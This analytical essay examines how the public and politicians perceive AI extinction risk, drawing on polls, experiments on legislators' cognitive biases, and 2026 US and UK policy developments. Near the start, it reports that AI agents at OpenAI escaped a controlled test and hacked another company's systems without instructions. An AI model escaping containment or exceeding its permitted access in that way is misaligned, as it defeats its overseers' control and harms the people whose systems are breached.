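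Low trust can be misplaced. The heads of AI companies have issued warnings as well as reassurances, and someone who ignores everything they say could miss a true warning. People may also act differently from what they tell pollsters. Only 47% of Americans told YouGov that they trusted AI a great deal or a fair amount to provide accurate information, yet people in Shaw and Nave's first experiment followed a chatbot's wrong advice about four times in five.

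### Before and after the incidents of 2026

In the summer of 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a controlled test and hacked into another company's systems. In September a researcher at Anthropic resigned publicly over the danger of extinction, and leaders of AI companies called for a slowdown. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 69% of respondents said they had followed the news about those calls. If people had neglected the danger because it was abstract, these events should have changed their minds, since an AI system had now gone rogue in real life.

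The best comparison uses answers to the same question from the same pollster. In September, Reuters/Ipsos found that 39% of Americans thought AI was having a negative impact on society, up from 36% in August and the highest share since it began asking in March. The September poll had 1,277 respondents. If the August poll was about as large, the 95% confidence interval for the change runs from a fall of about one point to a rise of about seven, so opinion may not have changed. August is also a late baseline, because OpenAI had already begun to disclose what its agents had done.

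In March, before any of these disclosures, the Quinnipiac University Poll asked people whether AI would do more harm or more good in their day-to-day lives. When it asked again in September, 53% said more harm, which Quinnipiac describes as little changed. But people could have become more afraid of extinction without changing this answer, because a break-in at a technology company doesn't affect most people's daily lives.

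In an April 2023 YouGov poll, 46% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that AI would end the human race. Three years later the figure was 45%, so the spread of chatbots over that period had apparently made no difference. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* compares 2023 with September 2026 and finds that concern rose from 42% to 61% among liberals and went from 45% to 44% among conservatives.

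Some of the rise among liberals probably came after April 2026, since the total had not risen by then. But this is weak evidence. If liberals make up about 30% of adults, a 19-point rise among them adds less than six points to the total, and sampling error in two surveys of about 1,000 people could hide most of that.

The split complicates the claim that concrete events overcome neglect, because liberals and conservatives could read about the same incidents. Conservatives may have heard about them from sources that played them down, or become less willing to accept a danger that the president dismisses. AI risk was not a partisan issue in 2023. If it is becoming one, the motivated reasoning that Thaler found on political subjects could start to affect beliefs about AI risk too.

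YouGov's 45% from April and Quinnipiac's 73% from September do not show that concern rose by 28 points. YouGov asked about AI causing "the end of the human race", which is stronger than Quinnipiac's wording about threatening its survival. In YouGov's poll, 18% of respondents chose "not sure", while only about 2% had no opinion in Quinnipiac's. Leaving out the undecided in both polls gives 54% and 74%, narrowing the gap to 20 points before allowing for the difference in wording.

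People were also more worried about humans using AI to do harm than about AI acting alone. In the Quinnipiac poll, 52% were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity and 33% about autonomous AI agents doing so. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports the same order in a poll taken on 16–18 September, although most respondents worried about both. The OpenAI incident, in which agents acted without instructions, may have raised fears of autonomous AI in particular, but nobody asked the question beforehand, so the polls can't show whether it did.

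We know even less about how people rank AI against other issues. The eight in ten Americans who told AP-NORC that human control of AI was highly important did not have to rank it against anything, and about as many said the same of protecting workers. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 73% thought it more important to develop AI safely than to stay ahead of other countries, but they were choosing between two AI policies. Neither result shows whether people now consider AI more important than the cost of living or health care. If they do, extinction may not be the reason, because Ortutay and Sanders report that the data centres that power AI have become a prominent issue in the midterm election campaigns.

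The Argument could answer this by asking voters again for their top two issues. If the incidents made an abstract danger feel real, the share naming AI should have risen well above 6%, with the largest increase among voters who already thought extinction likely. The magazine would also need to ask again a year later to see whether any increase had lasted.

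## Politicians and officials: experiments, surveys and decisions

Most Americans tell pollsters they want the government to help make AI safe, but politicians and officials decide what the government does. They might judge risks better than the public, because they have expert advisers and compare policies for a living, or they might do worse if the people who seek office are unusually prone to certain errors. Researchers have tested this by giving sitting politicians the same problems as ordinary citizens.

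### Members of parliament and citizens

*Nonrepresentative Representatives* (Sheffer, Loewen and colleagues, 2017) compared members of parliament (MPs) in Belgium, Canada and Israel with citizens of those countries on four tasks. The MPs did the tasks in face-to-face interviews in 2014 and 2015, and the citizens answered online.

The first task was a version of a problem devised by Tversky and Kahneman. In the original, a disease threatens 600 people, and participants choose between two programmes. One will certainly save 200 people, and the other has a one-third chance of saving everyone and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Half of the participants read the same options described in terms of deaths, so that the safe choice means 400 people will certainly die. The wording shouldn't matter, because the outcomes are identical, but people choose the gamble more often when they read about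 deaths.

The second task was about sunk costs, money already lost that shouldn't affect whether to spend more. A government had put $500 million into loans for small businesses and expected to get all of it back. After five years it was $50 million short in one version and $200 million short in the other. The department asked for another $100 million, and its officials projected that they would recover both the new money and the shortfall within a year. In the third task, participants said how large a public investment would have to be for them to wait two years for it. The results in the table come from the study's supplement, *Supporting Materials for “Non-Representative Representatives”*.

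| Task | MPs | Citizens |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the gamble when the text described lives saved | 41% | 36% |
| Chose the gamble when the text described deaths | 80% | 71% |
| Voted to extend the loan programme | 84% | 71% |
| Average later investment worth a two-year wait (study's units) | 14.31 | 14.63 |

The wording of the first task influenced 154 MPs about as much as it did citizens. The two groups differed most clearly on the loan programme, which MPs in all three countries were more willing to extend. In *This fallacy helps explain why Republicans have pursued such unpopular policies* (Good Authority, 2018), two of the researchers attribute this to the sunk-cost fallacy.

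The results don't establish that. If past losses drive people on, larger losses should make them keener to continue, but 86% of MPs extended the programme after the small loss and 81% after the large one, a difference that could be chance. The size of the loss also changed what the extension promised. Spending $100 million would bring back $150 million in one version and $300 million in the other. An MP could reasonably vote yes because they believed the officials' forecast, or no because the programme's first forecast had been wrong. Politicians may also trust departmental forecasts, or like business programmes, more than citizens do. To isolate the fallacy, the researchers needed a version in which a new programme with no losses offered the same return.

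The Canadian MPs were also unrepresentative. In 2015, the left-leaning New Democrats made up 59% of those interviewed but 33% of parliament, and they may have been more willing to extend a government programme. The Belgians, who made up two thirds of the MPs in this task, matched their parliaments more closely and were also more willing than citizens to extend the programme.

The third task gives little support for the common complaint that politicians can't see past the next election. MPs were about as patient as citizens. When told that an election would take place during the wait, they asked for slightly more (14.65 instead of 14.00), but the difference was not statistically significant, and the analysis included only 211 MPs.

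In the fourth task, MPs favoured whichever policy the researchers presented as the existing one more than citizens did. If this carries over to AI, MPs will tend to leave the rules as they are, whether those rules are strict or lax. This isn't necessarily a bias, because MPs need time and political favours to change a policy, and citizens answering a survey don't.

### Local politicians and unwelcome figures

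Researchers in the Netherlands gave 211 elected local politicians several tests of the conjunction fallacy. One was the Linda problem with the character's name changed. In another, some politicians estimated the chance that their municipality would make the headlines of all the major newspapers the following year, while others estimated the chance that it would do so because of a terrorist attack on King's Day, a public holiday. A third compared the chance of an earthquake in the province of Groningen with the chance of a natural disaster anywhere in the eastern half of the country.

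The politicians made the error in two of the three scenarios and showed scope insensitivity in one. The researchers suspected that their design might explain the exception. The earthquake scenario has a separate problem, because gas extraction causes the earthquakes in Groningen. Someone who doesn't count them as natural disasters could rate them as more likely than natural disasters without contradicting herself. The study still gives some reason to expect that a politician who reads a vivid story about one AI disaster will spend more to prevent that disaster than to prevent AI disasters in general.

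In 2019, Martin Baekgaard and colleagues published a study of motivated reasoning in 954 Danish politicians. They showed the politicians figures on how satisfied users were with two providers of a service, such as two schools, and asked which had done better. Some politicians saw neutral labels, while others learned that one provider was public and the other private. Politicians, like citizens, misread the figures more often when the correct answer went against their views on private provision.

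This is better evidence of motivated reasoning than most, because the figures had a correct reading whatever the politicians already believed. Baekgaard and colleagues had expected more evidence to weaken the bias, but it made prior attitudes matter more. If politicians read about AI in the same way, a fifth safety report may do less to persuade a hostile minister than the first. But the study tested views on public and private provision, which politicians have argued about for a long time, and many politicians have no settled position on AI to defend.

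### What officials say about AI

Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, surveyed elected officials from American counties, cities and townships before and after the release of ChatGPT. The share who wanted the government to regulate AI rose from 56% of 524 officials in 2022 to 74% of 504 in 2023. The share who expected AI's overall effect up to 2100 to be negative rose from 35% to 55%. Officials apparently became more worried because of a new product and the attention it received, even though there had been no disaster, but Hatz and colleagues can't rule out other causes.

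In 2023, 68% of Republicans and 84% of Democrats supported regulation, yet the two parties expected mostly similar harms. If Republicans had doubted the danger because they disliked regulation, they should have expected less harm. The parties seem to have disagreed about the remedy rather than the danger. But most of the harms in the survey were familiar ones such as surveillance and misinformation, so we can't tell whether the parties also agreed about extinction. Also, 52% of officials felt too poorly informed to make decisions about AI.

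In *AI and the Future of National Security*, Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026) report a survey of people with more experience of such decisions. They questioned 111 American national security practitioners between April and July 2026 for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank. The respondents included retired generals and former under secretaries, and 87% had worked for the US government.

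The think tank invited 350 people, found through its professional networks and participants' suggestions, and offered each $150. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues acknowledge that this may have attracted people who already considered AI an important issue. The Future of Life Institute supported the survey. The institute has called for a ban on developing superintelligent AI until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely.

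Participants estimated the chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than 10 million people before 2050, then said how high that chance could be before pursuing leadership in AI became unacceptable. In the most widely publicised result, a majority of national security experts put the risk at or above their limit, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's press release *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026).

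That majority is 61% of the 56 people who gave a definite answer to both questions. It includes about 25 people who chose a higher range for the risk than for their limit, and about nine who chose the same range for both. Someone who chose 1–5% both times may think the risk is 2% and accept 4%. So about 25 of the 111 participants clearly thought the risk was greater than society should accept. Many of the others named no limit.

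Some of the answers are hard to reconcile. The median participant gave a 33% chance that AI would operate outside human control within ten years, and according to the press release, the question was about losing control with no way to regain it. (The press release wrongly describes the result as 33% of participants expecting this.) Yet only 40% of participants gave at least a 5% chance that AI would kill 10 million people by 2050. Participants may expect an uncontrolled AI to do limited damage, or they may not have compared their answers.

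Most participants put the chance of extinction within 50 years below 1%, much lower than the 15% that the median American gave for extinction by 2100. But disbelief can't explain any failure to act by those who thought the risk of catastrophe exceeded their limit. They may have lacked the power to act. When asked what was missing from the country's defences against AI threats, 59% of participants named speed of response and 48% named legal and regulatory frameworks. In written answers, many said the government had too few experts of its own and relied on companies whose claims it couldn't check.

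### Briefing British parliamentarians

ControlAI, which campaigns to prevent the development of superintelligent AI, began contacting British parliamentarians in December 2024. Its staff brief politicians one-to-one on extinction risk, then ask them to sign a public statement. In an evaluation posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, lgonza and a co-author report that 125 politicians had signed by 5 May 2026, 93 of them in the House of Commons or the House of Lords and the rest in devolved legislatures. About three staff members had done most of the work, in more than 160 meetings.

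Of the politicians who had a meeting and had not already supported the campaign, about 48.5% signed afterwards. We would expect fewer to sign if politicians found extinction too abstract or too unpleasant to think about. But those who agreed to a meeting about superintelligence were probably more open to the subject than those who ignored the email. There was also no comparison group, so we don't know how many would have signed without a briefing.

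The wording of the statement also makes it easier to sign. In its only sentence about extinction, signatories note that Nobel Prize winners, AI scientists and company heads have called reducing the risk of extinction a global priority. A politician can agree that these people said this without agreeing with them. But signatories do assert that superintelligent AI would compromise national and global security, and that the United Kingdom should keep its promise to introduce binding regulation of the most powerful systems.

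A signature therefore shows that a politician will publicly support binding regulation, but not what probability she gives to extinction, how she ranks that risk against housing or hospitals, or how she would vote if her party leaders objected. Later actions are more informative. The House of Lords held two debates on superintelligence in January 2026. In March, a cross-party group of MPs proposed an amendment that would let a minister order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency. It had 11 co-sponsors, and the Commons had not considered it when lgonza and the co-author wrote their evaluation.

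Members of Torchbearer Community compared ControlAI with eight other British campaigns and judged it among the fastest and most efficient. They disclose a conflict of interest, since some ControlAI staff founded Torchbearer Community. They also acknowledge that collecting signatures is not the same as influencing policy. Friends of the Earth's Big Ask campaign collected 412 MPs' signatures, and Parliament passed the Climate Change Act in 2008. But about 200,000 people also wrote letters as part of that campaign, so MPs may have been responding to their voters.

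A small experiment could measure what the briefings do. Of the politicians who accept a meeting, ControlAI could brief a randomly chosen half this month and the rest next month. Researchers would ask both groups for private probability estimates and spending priorities before the second group's briefings began. They could repeat the questions six months later, after the politicians had heard from opponents of regulation.

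### A voluntary accord and binding laws

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the agreement is voluntary.

Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes four layers of oversight. Each company will monitor its models for dangerous capabilities and unintended hacking, set up an internal team to check that these controls work, hire an independent auditor or evaluator, and have a board committee oversee the results. The accord doesn't establish a common auditor or testing method, so companies have considerable freedom to decide who checks them and how.

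Trump has called warnings about AI a hoax, so his signing a voluntary agreement is some evidence that the summer's incidents made inaction harder to defend. It is weak evidence that he changed his mind about the danger, because he gave up little by signing. His administration's response to binding rules is better evidence of its priorities.

In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December, Trump signed an executive order creating a task force to challenge such laws in court. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) describes a Utah bill, proposed by the Republican Doug Fiefia, that would have required large AI developers to publish safety plans and report incidents. A state House committee approved it without dissent. In February 2026 the White House wrote that it was "categorically opposed"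 to the bill, which then died in the state Senate.

In September 2025 California adopted a law that, since January 2026, has required the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents, with fines for breaking the rules. Connecticut's governor signed a broad AI law in 2026 although a technology trade group had asked him to veto it. After xAI and the Justice Department sued, Colorado, by contrast, replaced its 2024 AI Act with a law based on giving people notice, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). A privacy group complained that the new law dropped important safety and testing requirements.

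California's law is evidence that politicians can act on a danger without a precedent. The state adopted it before the incidents of 2026, and it applies to catastrophes that AI had never caused. But its requirements are much weaker than a limit on development, so legislators may take the danger seriously enough to ask for reports but not to slow an industry.

Congress may soon set national AI rules. As introduced in July 2026, the bipartisan FRONTIER Act would have barred states from adding their own requirements on risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that one of the bill's sponsors, the Democrat Lori Trahan, released a revised outline on 19 November that would keep stronger state laws in force. Democrats had won control of both houses of Congress that month.

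### Explanations other than bias

Politicians may neglect prevention because voters don't reward it. In 2009 Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra compared American presidential election results in each county with federal spending on natural disasters. Voters rewarded the president's party for relief after a disaster but not for spending on preparation, even though Healy and Malhotra estimated that a dollar spent on preparation saved about $15 in future damage. Presidents therefore have an electoral reason to underspend on preparation even if they know what it is worth.

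Extinction makes this problem worse, because a politician who prevents it can't show voters the disaster they avoided, and no voters would be left to punish one who failed. But the incentive can change when voters take an interest. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites an exit poll in which more than half of voters in the midterm elections said that AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice. Trahan's revision came about two weeks later, as we would expect if politicians were following voters, though she may have wanted it all along and gained the power to insist on it. The poll combined AI with data centres, so we can't tell from it whether voters were thinking about extinction or about something else, such as their electricity bills.

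Fiefia, the Utah bill's sponsor, does not seem to have suffered for supporting it. Four months after the White House letter, he challenged a sitting state senator in the Republican primary and won with 69.5% of the vote. One race can't show that voters liked the bill. But the state senators who let it die may have worried more about the White House than about their voters, or may have trusted the White House's judgement. Either could explain their decision even if they did not find the danger too abstract.

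Rivalry between countries can also lead a well-informed official to accept a risk she dislikes. Suppose she thinks the chance of catastrophe is 10% if the United States and China both race to build advanced AI, 9% if only China does, and 2% if neither does. If the United States slows down alone, the risk falls by one percentage point and China may gain a military advantage, while if both slow down, the risk falls by eight points. She can therefore oppose a limit on the United States alone and support a treaty that limits both countries without contradicting herself.

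Some officials do seem to reason this way. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues quote the Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026, which states that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment means making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. The strategists may be wrong, and talk of rivalry can be an excuse, but they had considered the danger and judged delay to be worse.

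It is easier to count lobbying meetings than to show that they affected decisions. lgonza and the co-author found at least 530 meetings on AI policy between British ministers and the AI industry from late 2024 to the end of 2025. In the department responsible for technology, industry voices outnumbered others by 8.7 to 1. But ministers have good reasons to meet companies, and the count doesn't show what anyone said or whether a minister changed position. American companies have also lost important fights, including the Senate vote on the moratorium and the Connecticut law.

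Companies may have more influence through what they know. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, the trade group that opposed Connecticut's law, estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Most of that is extra tax revenue from faster use of AI, based on the association's own assumptions. A legislator with no economists of her own may use the figure because she has no other. This is epistemic deference, but not necessarily a mistake. A lack of expertise can't explain everything, because the British government has had its own institute for testing advanced AI since 2023, yet campaigners were still asking the government in 2026 to deliver the binding regulation it had promised.

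Politicians also disagree sincerely about which level of government should regulate AI. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) describes a December debate between Fiefia and the heads of the trade group and a privacy group. All three wanted more oversight of AI. The trade group's head wanted one national standard because conflicting state rules burden small businesses, while the privacy group's head wanted Congress to build on the strongest state laws. Fiefia defended the states' right to legislate but thought the federal government should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines. A state legislator who votes against a bill on extinction may therefore take the danger seriously but think the federal government should deal with it.

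### Telling the explanations apart

Voting records and public statements fit most of these explanations equally well. Researchers could learn more by changing one condition at a time, or by finding politicians who differ in only one relevant way.

| Explanation | Comparison | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Neglect of abstract danger | The same odds, harm and remedy, described through a past accident or through figures alone | Politicians give the danger less priority when they see only figures, even in private |
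| Electoral incentives | Politicians who are retiring and similar ones seeking re-election | Those retiring do more to prevent disasters |
| Lobbying | Politicians whom companies lobby before a vote and similar ones whom they don't | Lobbied politicians change position without learning anything new |
| Rivalry between states | A limit on one country alone or on both, with inspections | Support rises sharply when the rival is bound too |
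| Reliance on companies | Officials with and without an independent check of a company's claims | Officials with the check make different decisions |
| Sincere disagreement | Anonymous answers from officials with the same information and nothing to gain | They still disagree |

Each comparison has weaknesses. Retiring politicians may be looking for jobs in industry, and companies often choose to lobby people who already tend to agree with them. Sheffer and colleagues interviewed 18 departing members of Israel's parliament, far too few to show whether politicians think differently once they no longer need votes.

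Experiments avoid some of these problems but need many politicians. With 382 MPs, as in the sunk-cost task, researchers comparing two equal groups would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 14 percentage points. They could vary the description of the danger, the rival's commitment and the independent check separately in the same scenario, so that every MP's answer counted towards all three comparisons. Each MP would then choose between spending on AI safety and spending on an established programme, once anonymously and once in an answer the researchers would publish. If MPs gave AI safety more money when anonymous, pressure from voters, parties or donors would be a likely reason. If they gave it equally little both times, the pressure of answering publicly could not explain the low spending.
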